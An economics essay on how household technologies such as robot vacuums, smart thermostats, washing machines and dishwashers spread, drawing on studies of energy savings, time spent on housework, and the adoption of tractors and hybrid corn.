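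Shipments also include replacements. If robots lasted five years and makers had shipped 24 million in each of the last five, 120 million would be in use. The world has more than two billion households, so at most about 6% of them would have one. CTA's *2026 U.S. Consumer Technology Ownership & Market Potential Study* (2026) counts 129 million occupied homes in the United States, and the 13% with a robot come to about 17 million. If each robot lasted six years, Americans would have to buy nearly three million a year just to keep ownership at that level.

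Figures for ownership in other countries are scarce. Schneiders and colleagues cite a figure of 11% of Danish households in 2020. The logistic curves above put American ownership at about 7% that year, so Denmark was ahead, but not by enough to suggest a different kind of market. A figure for China, home to most of the leading brands, would be more informative, but it can't be calculated from sales data. IDC reports that vacuum shipments grew fastest in the Middle East and Africa (96%) and in central and eastern Europe (40%). Part of the worldwide growth therefore comes from robots reaching new countries, which can continue for years even if ownership levels off at 15–20% of homes in each country.

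### iRobot's bankruptcy

iRobot filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025) reports that its main supplier, the Chinese company Picea, would take control and that shareholders would lose everything. Picea already had a strong hand. According to Bloomberg Law's *Carlyle Sells Debt of Roomba Maker as Bankruptcy Risks Loom* (2025), iRobot owed it about $161 million for manufacturing, and a Picea subsidiary had bought a further $191 million of iRobot's debt from an investment firm. The takeover went into effect on 23 January 2026, as ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation* records.

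Miller puts iRobot's market value at more than $4.5 billion in early 2021 and $41 million at the time of the filing. Amazon agreed to buy the company in August 2022, but the deal collapsed in January 2024 after European competition regulators objected.

The worldwide market for robot vacuums grew in the year iRobot failed. Rosner-Uddin (2025), in *Roomba maker iRobot swept into bankruptcy*, blames the failure on cheaper rivals, which should make adoption faster. iRobot was also still selling a lot of robots in the United States, where Liebergall (2025), in *Roomba bites the dust*, gives it 42% of the market. IDC, however, ranks the Chinese company Roborock first there in 2025, so the 42% may refer to an earlier period or a different way of counting.

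iRobot's bankruptcy is weak evidence that demand fell short of investors' hopes. If most American homes had been buying their first robot vacuum in the early 2020s, iRobot might have sold enough to survive alongside its competitors. But it could also have failed in a fast-growing market if its robots cost more to make than its competitors' or did less for the price.

### A forecast of automated housework

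Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The future(s) of unpaid work*, asked 65 experts on AI in Britain and Japan how much housework and care work machines could take over. They questioned the experts between September 2020 and June 2021, showed each of them the others' answers and reasons, and let them revise their own. For each of 17 tasks, the experts estimated the percentage of the time people spent on it that "can be automated" within five and ten years:

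| Estimate | Share of time |
|---|---|
| All tasks, within five years | 27% |
| All tasks, within ten years | 39% |
| Housework, within ten years | 44% |
| Care work, within ten years | 28% |
| Grocery shopping, within ten years | 59% |
| Physical childcare, within ten years | 21% |

The experts' estimates of how much of the time could be automated within ten years ranged from 9% to 72%. British experts averaged 42% and Japanese experts 36%. Male experts were more optimistic than female experts in Britain but less optimistic in Japan. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many of the Japanese men had little experience of housework.

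The five-year forecasts fell due between September 2025 and June 2026, and the ten-year ones fall due in 2030–31. The experts were asked what would be technically possible, so ownership figures cannot settle whether they were right. Actual use can fall far short of what is possible, as it has with vacuuming. The Danish study found that a robot could do all the vacuuming in about half of the homes that had one. If 13% of American homes have a robot, and the robots do all the vacuuming in half of those homes and half of it in the rest, they do about 10% of the country's vacuuming. This assumes that homes with robots need as much vacuuming as other homes. A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2002 that machines would be able to do most vacuuming would still have overestimated the share they actually do by several times.

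Vacuuming is also a small part of housework. Only about 10% of the cleaning tasks in the Swiss diaries involved an ordinary vacuum cleaner. The experts' averages weight every task equally, however much time people spend on it, so 39% is not an estimate of the total hours machines could save.

The experts also considered more than technical feasibility. Many of those who explained why care would be hard to automate wrote about whether people would accept it, although the instructions had told them to ignore this. A fair check would be to equip a group of homes with the best machines available and compare the hours spent on each task before and after. Those hours would have to include clearing floors and freeing stuck robots, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues left out because they did not consider new tasks that automation creates.

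## Whether thermostats and appliances delivered their promised savings

Every payback time so far depends on an estimate of what the machine saves. The smart thermostat is a good way to check such estimates because its savings show up on a metered energy bill. It is also small and fairly cheap, and it needs little attention once set up.

An ordinary thermostat holds the last temperature someone chose. A smart one follows a schedule of target temperatures, or setpoints, so the house can cool down while the family sleeps or is at work. The owner can also change the temperature from a phone. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) points out that in theory these features can raise energy use as well as lower it.

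In 2019, thermostat maker ecobee's website advertised savings of up to 23% on heating and cooling costs, and Nest's advertised 10–12% on heating and 15% on cooling. Ecobee calculated its savings against a home kept at one constant temperature, so its figure doesn't apply to people who already turn the heating down at night. Nest's figures come from a company study of early adopters, who had chosen to buy the thermostat.

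American households spend a little over $2,200 a year on energy, and almost 40% of their energy use is for heating and cooling. If spending divides the same way, heating and cooling cost about $880 a year. A thermostat with an illustrative installed price of $200 would pay for itself in one year if it cut that cost by ecobee's 23%, and in 2.3 years if it cut it by 10%.

About 4% of American households had a smart thermostat in the mid-2010s. Ownership has probably risen a good deal since then, partly because of subsidies. By 2019, 170 energy companies were subsidising smart thermostats, and every household in Nevada could get one free.

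### The California experiment

Brandon and colleagues recruited 1,385 households at malls, markets and festivals in northern and central California in 2012 and early 2013. All owned their home and had central air conditioning, a smartphone and fast internet. The researchers offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat, with professional installation, to a randomly chosen half of the households. The other half kept their old thermostats. In the first group, 73% of homes got the new thermostat, 8% had a problem that prevented installation, and 19% declined it, although they had volunteered for the study.

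The energy data run from July 2012 to December 2013, with hourly readings for electricity and daily readings for gas. More than a quarter of the first group never got the thermostat, so the researchers had to scale up the difference between the groups to estimate the saving in a home that did. For example, if the first group had used 1% less energy on average, the saving in a home with the thermostat would be 1%/0.73, or about 1.4%.

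The thermostat reduced electricity use by 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.70%, but neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. California's official engineering estimates had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas in similar homes.

The gas result is more convincing than the electricity result. Its margin of error rules out savings above about 2.2%, so the official prediction was too high for these homes. The margin for electricity is nearly four percentage points either way. Even for their most detailed estimate, Brandon and colleagues report a standard error too large to rule out the predicted 1.3%, although they say the estimate does so. The experiment could even have missed Nest's advertised 15% saving on cooling, which would be only 3% of a home's total electricity use if air conditioning accounts for a fifth of it.

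The thermostats seemed to cut electricity use by 4.0% on the 18 days when the utility asked customers to use less power. They showed no such effect during alerts from the state's grid operator, and Brandon and colleagues tested so many subsets of the data that a few positive results could be due to chance.

### What people did with the thermostat

The researchers also had a log of nearly four million heating and cooling events from 372 homes, mostly in northern California. Almost everyone programmed a schedule, usually on the day of installation. The average setpoints were about 64°F for heating and 79°F for cooling, slightly more energy-saving than the 68°F and 78°F that the US Department of Energy recommends. But people overrode the schedule an average of 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Brandon and colleagues conclude that this behaviour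 cancelled the savings.

To support this, Brandon and colleagues divided the northern homes by how people used the thermostat. Homes with more scheduled setpoints than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less. Those figures are close to what the makers advertised. However, the researchers acknowledge that people who program a thermostat carefully might save gas with any thermostat.

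Other results from the same comparison fit the override explanation less well. Homes with few overrides should have saved the most, but they did not use significantly less gas than the control group. Among homes offered a thermostat, those missing from the log used 12% more gas than the control group, though many of them never had the thermostat installed. A thermostat cannot have raised gas use in a home without one, so these groups must have differed in other ways.

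The log also has no data on the control group. If those households were already turning their old thermostats down at night, a smart thermostat could have saved little more energy, whether or not people overrode its settings.

Some other trials did find savings. Brandon and colleagues cite two reports for the Californian utility PG&E and a 2017 study by Park and colleagues, which together put the savings at roughly 1–6%. Brandon and colleagues consider this work better than the makers' own studies, but criticise it for using monthly or weekly energy data. On an energy bill of $2,200 a year, a 6% saving would pay for a $200 thermostat in a year and a half, while a 1% saving would take nine years. The same percentage would save more money where heating bills are higher than in California.

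It is unclear whether a smart thermostat saves enough energy to pay for itself. It may still be worth buying for comfort, because it lets people turn up the heating from bed. The payback formula leaves out that benefit. Households that bought one for comfort may be quite satisfied even if their bills never fell.

### Free weatherization in Michigan

The federal Weatherization Assistance Program pays for insulation, new windows or a new furnace in the homes of low-income families. In *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015) studied more than 30,000 households in southeast Michigan that appeared to qualify. The work was worth over $5,000 a home on average and cost the family nothing. The researchers estimated that the energy saved over the life of the improvements was worth between $1,500 and a little over $3,600 to the household.

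In March 2011 they began a campaign to persuade a randomly chosen quarter of these households to apply. Their staff made almost 7,000 home visits, placed 23,500 automated calls and sent out more than 15,000 door hangers and postcards. They then made about 9,000 personal phone calls and 2,700 visits to help people with the forms. The campaign cost about $450,000, or more than $1,000 for each home that received the work.

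The campaign raised the share of households that applied from 2% to 15%, and the share that had their homes weatherized from less than 1% to almost 6%. Fowlie and colleagues see this as a sign that taking part was very burdensome for reasons other than money. Applicants had to produce utility bills, proof of earnings, social security numbers and the deeds to the house, and then put up with builders in their home.

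The experiment does not measure that hassle directly. A family that expected to save $1,500 and valued its time at $10 an hour would have been right to refuse only if the application and the building work were at least as unpleasant as 150 hours of labour. That seems too high, especially with someone helping to fill in the forms. Many families probably doubted the savings, or distrusted a stranger who offered them $5,000 of free building work.

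The 6% figure also overstates how many families refused. More than half of the applicants in the campaign group did not have the work done, and the program gives priority to some eligible households over others. The share who applied is a better measure of interest, but it was below a quarter even among households the staff spoke to.

The families that took part without any encouragement had more to gain. Auditors projected that the work would save them 64 million British thermal units of energy a year, compared with 55 million for participants in the campaign group. The unencouraged families were also poorer, with an average income of about $17,000 compared with $20,000. Some of the households that did not take part may therefore have judged correctly that they would benefit less.

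### The energy efficiency gap

Economists use the term "energy efficiency gap" for the difference between the energy-saving investments that appear worthwhile and those that people make. They disagree about why the gap exists, and the reason determines whether it is evidence against the assumption that people quickly adopt what pays for itself.

One explanation is that consumers make mistakes. They may not know how much energy an appliance uses, or may give too little attention to future bills. This view has influenced American policy. According to the National Academies, the Department of Energy starts its analysis of appliance standards by presuming that markets are imperfect, and consumer mistakes are one possible imperfection.

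The other explanation is that the projected savings were too high from the start. The best evidence comes from the same weatherization program. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, found that engineers had projected more than three times the savings that households made. The work cost about twice what it saved, and the average return was about −7.8% a year. The study did not find that weatherized homes were significantly warmer, so families do not seem to have taken the missing savings as extra comfort.

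For homes that applied without encouragement, the auditors projected savings of $2.07 for every dollar spent. If the true savings were less than a third of that, each dollar returned under 70 cents. A family paying with its own money would have been right to refuse the work, though it would have looked irrational to anyone who trusted the projection.

That argument does not explain why families turned down free work, since even the smaller savings would have cost them nothing. They must have refused because of hassle, distrust or a mistake. Fowlie and colleagues conclude that if the hassle is great, the gap is narrower than it appears. But if distrust kept families from accepting a genuine offer, some of them did miss a good investment.

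Subsidies for efficient appliances also had little effect on how efficient the machines people bought were. *Belt and Suspenders and More* examines American rebates for refrigerators, clothes washers and dishwashers, using sales records from a large retailer. At most, the rebates reduced the expected energy use of refrigerators by 0.35%, or less than two kilowatt-hours a year. These figures come from the manufacturers' own energy ratings, so they can't be used to check whether the ratings were accurate.

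Overstated savings therefore probably account for much of the gap, at least for weatherization. To show that consumers are making a mistake, researchers need a case where the savings are real and the hassle is small. Owning a dishwasher but never running it is closer to such a case than forgoing insulation is.

### Did appliances reduce the hours of housework?

The main benefit of a washing machine or vacuum cleaner is time, which no meter records, so researchers have to rely on diaries of how people spent their day. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek used such diaries to argue in *Time Spent in Housework*, an article in Scientific American, that appliances had saved American housewives no time. She reported that women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in 1924 and 55 in 1966.

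Vanek's early figures came from twelve studies, mostly of farm women, that the government funded under a 1925 act. One, described in the National Agricultural Library's *USDA Time-Use Studies*, collected 513 records in Oregon. The farm women in that study worked 63.7 hours a week, including about 52 hours of housework. Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (2008) used many of the original studies to calculate an average of 51.9 hours, which hardly varied between farms and towns, or between the 1920s and the 1950s.

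The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in a 1983 book, and later in Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, that families raised their standards as machines made each task easier. They changed their sheets and underwear more often, and vacuumed their rugs every week instead of beating them twice a year. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. Time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964.

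Housewives also took over work that other people had done. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of servants fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million while the number of households grew, so the number of servants per thousand households fell from 91 to 58. Washing machines replaced laundresses and commercial laundries. Once families had cars, shops stopped delivering, and by the 1970s women spent about one working day a week on the road and in shops, up from less than two hours in the 1920s.

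If Cowan is right, a washing machine could be worth buying even if the hours spent on laundry stayed the same. A housewife who washed ten times as much in roughly the same time needed only about a tenth as long per pound. She could have washed the old amount in well under an hour a week and saved more than five hours. If she chose cleaner clothes instead, she presumably valued them at least as much as the time. The benefit was smaller if she washed more only because the neighbours did.

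Ramey found other evidence that modern equipment did not reduce housework. In the Oregon data, women with electricity and plumbing spent about as much time on it as women without them, after allowing for children and education. In Mississippi in 1943, black and white housewives both did about 53 hours of housework a week, although most of the black families had no water supply in the house. Poorer families had smaller homes to clean, and Ramey suggests they also cooked and cleaned less.

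In economic theory, cheaper appliances do not necessarily reduce housework hours. In a simple model of Ramey's, the result depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour in housework. When machines become cheaper, the ratio of paid hours to housework rises if ε is above 1, falls if ε is below 1, and stays the same if ε is exactly 1. Cheaper appliances therefore need not move women into paid work, though they do in the model of Greenwood and colleagues.

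### When housework did decline

Vanek's critics point to a later period. Gershuny and Robinson (1988) compared the 1960s with the 1980s in two countries and found that women did substantially less housework than women in similar circumstances had done twenty years earlier. Men did a little more. A later study, *45-Year Trends in Women’s Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure*, also found a large fall in the United States after 1965:

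| Group | Period | Change in hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Housewives (Vanek) | 1924–1966 | +3 |
| Women aged 18–64 (Ramey) | 1900–1965 | −6 |
| Women aged 18–64 (Ramey) | 1965–2005 | −12 |
| Women aged 19–64 (*45-Year Trends*) | 1965–2010 | −12.4 |
| Women without a job (*45-Year Trends*) | 1965–2010 | −16.6 |
| Women with a job (*45-Year Trends*) | 1965–2010 | −6.8 |
| Prime-age men (Ramey) | 1900–2005 | +13 |

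These results conflict less than the argument suggests, because Vanek's comparison ends about where Gershuny and Robinson's begins. Vanek's results for the earlier period conflict more with those of the economist Stanley Lebergott, who estimated that housewives' hours fell by about 42 a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced his estimate to two errors. Lebergott had taken one figure from a table that included the work of servants and other family members, and another from an activist's hypothetical example.

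Ramey's figures for the years before 1965 also have a weakness. She assumed that family size, children's ages and education affected housework throughout the period as they had in the 1920s. An effect of appliances could therefore show up only as a mismatch between her figures and the first national survey, in 1965, and she found a close match.

New kitchen machines are unlikely to explain the later decline in housework. About nine of the twelve hours of decline that Ramey finds after 1965 came by 1975, when most households still had neither a dishwasher nor a microwave oven. Gershuny and Robinson still found a decline after allowing for changes such as women taking paid jobs and having fewer children, and housework hours fell most among women without jobs. Washers and refrigerators were already common by 1965, so they could explain the decline only if their effect was delayed.

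Part of the disagreement is about what counts as housework. Ramey found that housewives in the 1960s spent less time on food and clothing than those in the 1920s, but more on shopping, travel, household management and looking after other people. Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, describes the same shift. Someone who counts only cooking and cleaning will find a larger time saving than someone who also counts driving to the supermarket.

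Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, returned to the diaries behind Vanek's tables, many of which had survived in the US National Archives. They compared these diaries with later ones, covering 85 years in all, and rejected her claim. Those 85 years include the decades after 1965, when the other studies also show a decline, so a lower total today does not by itself prove Vanek wrong about the years before 1965.

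### Comparing owners with non-owners

Bittman, Rice and Wajcman object in *Appliances and their impact* that both sides had used the passage of time as a proxy for appliance ownership. They instead compared owners with non-owners in the 1997 Australian survey and found that appliances saved little time. Women in that survey averaged about 40 minutes a day on laundry and clothes care, and men about five, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Social Trends, 1999*.

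Gershuny answered in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004) that differences between people at one moment cannot show how a person's behaviour changes over time. A family with three muddy children is more likely to buy a dryer and also has more washing to do. If the family does seven hours of laundry a week with the dryer and would do nine without it, the dryer saves two hours. But comparing the family with a childless couple who have no dryer and do three hours makes the dryer seem to add four.

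Bittman and colleagues knew of this problem, but Gershuny did not think they had avoided it. The California researchers avoided it by randomly choosing whom to offer a thermostat. None of the studies in the housework dispute assigned washing machines or dryers at random, so they give no reliable figure for the hours a machine saves, which is H in the payback formula.

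## Why some machines spread fast and others slowly

Television took about four years to spread from 10% to 50% of American homes, while the dishwasher took about 34. The table compares them with the other machines. The years are rough estimates, interpolated with logistic curves between the nearest known ownership figures. A week of wages means 40 hours of factory pay.

| Machine | Years from 10% to 50% | Price in weeks of wages | Supervision time left | Best alternative | Installation needs | Main beneficiary |
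|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 4 | No figure | None | Radio, cinema | A station within range | Whole family |
| Microwave oven | 7 | 2.4 (1975) | A few minutes | Ordinary oven | Socket, counter space | Whoever cooks |
| Colour television | 10 | 4.4 (1971) | None | Black-and-white set | A station within range | Whole family |
| Refrigerator | 12 | At least 5.7 (1940) | Almost none | Icebox | Electricity | Whole family |
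| Washing machine | 22 | 6.6 (1925) | Most of the wash, until the automatic | Laundry or laundress | Electricity, room for tubs | Housewife |
| Dishwasher | 34 | 1.7 (1970) | Loading and unloading | The sink | Hot water, drain, gap between cupboards | Whoever washes up |
| Robot vacuum | Not yet at 50% (13% in 2026) | 0.3–1 | Clearing floors, emptying, rescuing | Ordinary vacuum cleaner | Low door sills, clear floors | Whoever vacuums |
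| Smart thermostat | No recent figure | 0.2 | Little after set-up | Old thermostat, turned down at night | Connection to the heating | Whoever pays the bill |

The prices of the microwave, colour television and dishwasher come from the Dallas Fed's *Time Well Spent* (1997), which converted the list prices of particular models into hours of factory work. The washer and refrigerator figures are dollar prices divided by the wages in the same publication. The last two rows use illustrative prices and a wage of $25 an hour.

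With eight machines and five characteristics, it is easy to find an explanation that fits by chance. For example, machines that benefit the whole family mostly spread fast, but the microwave, which is not one of them, also spread fast. Comparing machines that cost about the same is more useful.

### Machines with the same price

The Dallas Fed gives these prices in hours of factory work:

| Machine | First price | 1954–1967 | 1970–1975 | 1997 |
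|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 553 (1911) | 138 (1956) | 72 (1970) | 26 |
| Dishwasher | 463 (1913) | 140 (1954) | 69 (1970) | 28 |
| Refrigerator | 3,162 (1916) | 333 (1958) | 112 (1970) | 68 |
| Microwave oven | 2,467 (1947) | 176 (1967) | 97 (1975) | 15 |
| Colour television | 562 (1954) | No figure | 174 (1971) | 23 |

From the 1950s on, a dishwasher cost almost exactly as much as a washing machine. Yet in 1960, 74% of American homes had a washing machine and only 7% had a dishwasher. Refrigerators cost more than either machine and spread faster. Colour televisions also spread much faster than dishwashers, though around 1970 they cost two and a half times as much.

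Price therefore explains little about why one machine spread faster than another. Either the slower machines did too little for their owners, in which case most households were right to wait, or adoption friction stopped people from buying machines that were worth their price.

### When it pays to wait

A household may do better by waiting even when a machine would already pay for itself, because next year's model will be cheaper or better. Suppose the machine costs C and brings a net benefit of B a year, including the value of time saved. Waiting a year costs the household B. In return, it keeps the interest on C, pays a lower price and avoids a year of wear. Buying now is the better choice if

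B > (i + g + δ)C

where i is the interest rate, g is the rate at which the price of a machine of constant quality falls, and δ is the share of its value that wears out each year. Payback time is C/B, so the household should buy once the payback time falls below 1/(i + g + δ).

Greenwood and colleagues estimate g from prices since about 1950, measured in hours of work and adjusted for quality. Prices fell by 5.7% a year for washers and dishwashers, 8.1% for refrigerators and 12.8% for microwaves. With interest at 5% and wear at 8% a year, a household should buy a machine once its payback time is below 5.3 years for a washer or dishwasher, 4.7 years for a refrigerator and 3.9 years for a microwave.

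The microwave shows how this rule can produce a gradual spread without any friction. Suppose the oven saves an hour a week, and households differ in how much they value that hour:

| Value of an hour, as a share of the factory wage | Payback time in 1967 | Payback time in 1975 | Year the purchase becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.8 years | 2.7 years | 1970 |
| 35% | 9.7 years | 5.3 years | 1979 |
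| 20% | 16.9 years | 9.3 years | 1985 |

Microwave ownership passed 10% around 1979 and 50% around 1986. The rule would reproduce these dates if a tenth of households valued an hour at 35% of the factory wage or more, and about half valued it at 20% or more. Nobody measured those values, so the match shows only that households sensibly waiting to buy could account for the whole curve.

### A model of households that wait

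Greenwood and colleagues build the same choice into a model of the American economy. Each household gets satisfaction from goods it buys, from leisure, and from goods it makes at home, such as meals and clean clothes. It makes home goods according to

n = min(d, ζh)

Here n is the quantity of home goods, d is the services the household's appliances provide, h is hours of housework, and ζ (zeta) is how much an hour of housework produces. The smaller of d and ζh limits n, so extra hours of housework don't increase n without the appliances to match.

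A household can use the old method, which takes 58 hours of housework a week and needs no purchase, or buy a set of modern appliances, which provides eight times the services and takes only 18 hours. It must buy the whole set or nothing. This restriction makes adoption gradual. If households could buy any small amount of appliance services, all of them would buy a little immediately, at any price.

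Every five years, a household in the model that doesn't own the set of appliances compares its lifetime satisfaction if it buys now with its lifetime satisfaction if it waits. The price in hours of work falls 8.3% a year, so waiting five years cuts it by about a third. Households can borrow against their future income and know all future prices, which Greenwood and colleagues call "a heroic assumption". Rich households buy first because the price takes a smaller share of their lifetime income.

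Greenwood and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match conditions in 1900 and 1980, including the share of married women with jobs and spending on appliances. They did not fit the spread of appliances between those years. In the simulation, ownership spreads gradually from the richest households to the poorest, while housework falls and married women's employment climbs to 54% by 1980. The early rise in ownership is slow, "disappointingly so" in their words. They attribute this to the model's all-or-nothing choice and expect a model in which separate appliances arrive over time to do better.

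Households in the model adopt slowly even though they face no credit limits, so slow adoption alone is not evidence of such limits. But the model is much less convincing as an explanation of why American households waited, because it implies early prices far above the recorded ones. A full set of appliances costs 264 hours of work in the mid-1980s. Working back at 8.3% a year, it would have cost about 88,000 hours in 1915, or 50 years of full-time work. The Dallas Fed's prices from 1910 to 1916 for a washing machine, refrigerator, dishwasher and electric range add up to about 4,500 hours, or two and a half years of work.

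Quality accounts for part of the gap, since the early machines were far worse than a set from the 1980s. But a family in 1915 could buy a crude machine at its actual price, an option missing from the model. The price data also start only around 1950, so the model's earlier prices are extrapolations.

The benefit is doubtful too. Greenwood and colleagues use Lebergott's figures for housework, which fall from 58 to 18 hours. Ramey traced Lebergott's estimate of a similar fall to errors. A model that exaggerates both the price and the benefit could still produce a plausible ownership curve.

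Rich households bought first, but this does little to show whether income or a lack of savings and credit determined when families bought, because both explanations predict that order. Income also explains little about washing machine ownership in the 1930s. Among New England families with the same income, ownership varied widely with the size of their city, and a model in which income decides who buys first cannot account for those gaps.

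Differences between countries give the model some support. Adamopoulou and colleagues report that 36% of households in Brazil and 64% in Mexico had a washing machine in 2005, compared with 82% in the United States. People have to work longer to buy an appliance where wages are lower. But many homes in poorer countries also lack running water, and paid domestic help is cheaper there, so price may be only part of the reason.

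### The farm tractor

The tractor is a better test of whether delay was rational, because researchers can measure what farmers paid and earned. Between 1920 and 1960, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 26 million to about three million as tractors replaced them. Many economists thought farmers switched too slowly. The average tractor's price was about as low in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet most farmers bought in the later decades.

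Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) argue in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that farmers had good reasons to delay buying tractors. The typical tractor's price changed little after 1920, but its quality more than doubled by 1955. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors did, so keeping them became much more expensive when wages rose.

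In the model, farmers can freely rent tractors, horses and land and hire workers. Each year they choose the most profitable mix at that year's prices. The elasticity of substitution between tractor and horse services is about 5.5, so a modest change in their relative cost leads to a large switch from one to the other. The elasticity is 1.7 between tractors and labour and 1.1 between horses and labour, so farmers could replace workers more easily with tractors than with horses.

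With actual prices and wages as inputs, the model closely matches the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. Manuelli and Seshadri then held one input fixed at a time. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few, especially after 1940. Fixing the price of horses makes hardly any difference.

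The match is close partly because Manuelli and Seshadri chose parameters that reproduce the ratio of tractors to farm output in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity so that farm output was right in every year. They also averaged prices over five years, which they acknowledge substitutes, in a sense, for the adjustment costs the model omits. After 1940 the model's farmers get rid of their horses much faster than real farmers did, which suggests that the model still leaves out some friction.

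Earlier researchers had found more farmers who should have bought a tractor but had not. Manuelli and Seshadri cite Sally Clarke, who estimated that in the Corn Belt in 1929 there was one such farmer for every farmer who owned a tractor. Clarke attributed this to limited access to credit. Later improvements to tractors do not refute her estimate, because they did not change what a 1929 tractor could do. But a farmer who expected much better tractors might still have been right to wait.

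A third explanation is that early tractors suited only a few kinds of farm work. In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, Gross finds that tractors spread quickly in those kinds of work and then stalled until manufacturers made them more versatile. An average over all farms hides this pattern and makes farmers look reluctant, when many were waiting for a tractor that could do their work.

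### Hybrid corn

The best evidence that profit affects the speed of adoption comes from hybrid corn, a cross between specially bred parent lines that yielded about 15–20% more than ordinary corn. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to its spread in each American state and in smaller districts. He could then compare places using three numbers, which were the starting date, speed and ceiling of adoption.

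Breeders had to develop a separate corn hybrid for each region, so the seed became available at different times. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) dates its arrival in an area by the year farmers there planted 10% of their corn acreage with it. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Seed companies went first to areas where farms grew the most corn, because they expected to earn more there. Alabama farmers looked slow to adopt hybrid corn partly because no good local hybrid was on sale until the mid-1940s.

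Once farmers could get hybrid seed, they adopted it fastest where it earned them the most. A 15% gain in yield adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only three on land that yields 20. In the fastest areas, where the logistic speed r was about 1, hybrid corn went from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years. Where r was half that, the same rise took eight. Profit also affected the ceiling. By 1959 almost all corn in the Corn Belt was hybrid, compared with 30–60% in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where the seed often wasn't profitable.

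Richer farming areas may have adopted hybrid corn faster for reasons other than profit. Griliches concedes that poor people and poor corn usually went together in the United States, so the effect of low profits is hard to separate from that of low education or income. The western plains help separate them, because farmers there were not especially poor but still planted less hybrid corn. Griliches also tried to explain differences between states by adding living standards, but this did not work. Personality and education might still determine which individual farmers try a new seed first.

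Higher profits sped up adoption, but there was still friction. If farmers had known exactly what the seed would earn, all those who stood to gain would have planted it as soon as they could buy enough. Griliches thinks they needed time to become convinced, and that a large difference in yield is easier to notice than a small one. Most farmers first tried the seed on a small part of their land. Households could not start small with a washing machine, but Maytag's free demonstrations let them see one work before buying it.

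Household machines faced a problem similar to that of local seed, because many homes had no electricity to run them. According to econlife, 35% of American families had electric lighting in 1920 and 8% had a washing machine. If all those machines were in homes with electricity, 23% of such homes had one in 1920, almost the same as the 24% that Scott gives for 1925. In that case, nearly all the growth over those five years came from families who had just got electricity. Television also spread more slowly across the country because some areas got stations late.

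### How strong is the evidence for friction?

Credit limits matter most when a machine costs many weeks of pay. They probably delayed some purchases of refrigerators and washing machines before the Second World War, and British governments used them to discourage buying in the 1950s. They are a poor explanation for the dishwasher's slow spread in America after 1970, because a dishwasher cost less than two weeks' wages and millions of families were buying colour televisions that cost more than four.

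Housing is harder to classify, because a family can often make room for a machine if it pays enough. Suppose an $800 dishwasher saves 79 hours a year and costs $10 a year more to run than washing by hand. If an hour is worth $10, the dishwasher pays for itself in about a year, or in 3.6 years if the family must also spend $2,000 altering the kitchen. If an hour is worth only $5, it takes about two years without the alterations and more than seven with them, so it makes sense to wait until the kitchen needs replacing anyway. Lack of space is friction in the strict sense only when no reasonable sum would solve it, as when a tenant's landlord refuses permission.

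There is little direct evidence that bargaining within the family affected how fast machines spread. Scott and Pavlisa found no significant link between owning a machine and the wife's share of earnings. Still, other family members plausibly had little reason to press for a washer, because the housewife had the most to gain from it. Scott quotes an appliance trade magazine's complaint that the washer had "no luxury appeal, and no entertainment value" and that a family could always postpone buying one.

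The evidence for habit is strongest among households that already own the machine. About a fifth of American dishwasher owners don't use theirs, though most of that fifth would probably benefit from doing so. Maytag's sales formula, however, is evidence against habit. Two of every three families who kept a washer on trial did not buy it. They had seen it work at home, so ignorance of what it could do probably didn't stop them. They may have lacked the money or decided it was not worth the price.

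Lack of competition may not be the main reason households adopted machines slowly, since firms do compete and show little sign of adopting much faster. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a survey of 265 innovations, most of which took 15–30 years to go from 10% to 90% of adoption. Steam locomotives took 54 years, and an improved type of steel furnace took more than 20. In American homes, the refrigerator took a little over 20 years, and the washing machine still has not reached 90%. The comparison is loose, because a furnace is expensive and lasts for decades.

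Factories were slow to use electricity well, too. The blog Conversable Economist summarises the economist Paul David's history of electrification. Generators had powered electric lights since the 1870s, but the large gains in factory productivity came only in the 1920s. Older factories ran all their machines from one source of power through a system of gears. Giving each machine its own motor allowed a better layout, but firms needed time to work out what that layout should be, even though competition gave them a reason to hurry.

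### Which explanation fits each machine

Rational delay fits the refrigerator and the microwave best, because both spread quickly once they became cheaper and better. Confirming this for the refrigerator would require the ice and electricity bills of similar families with and without one in the 1930s. If many families without a refrigerator could have recovered its price within about five years, friction mattered more than it seems.

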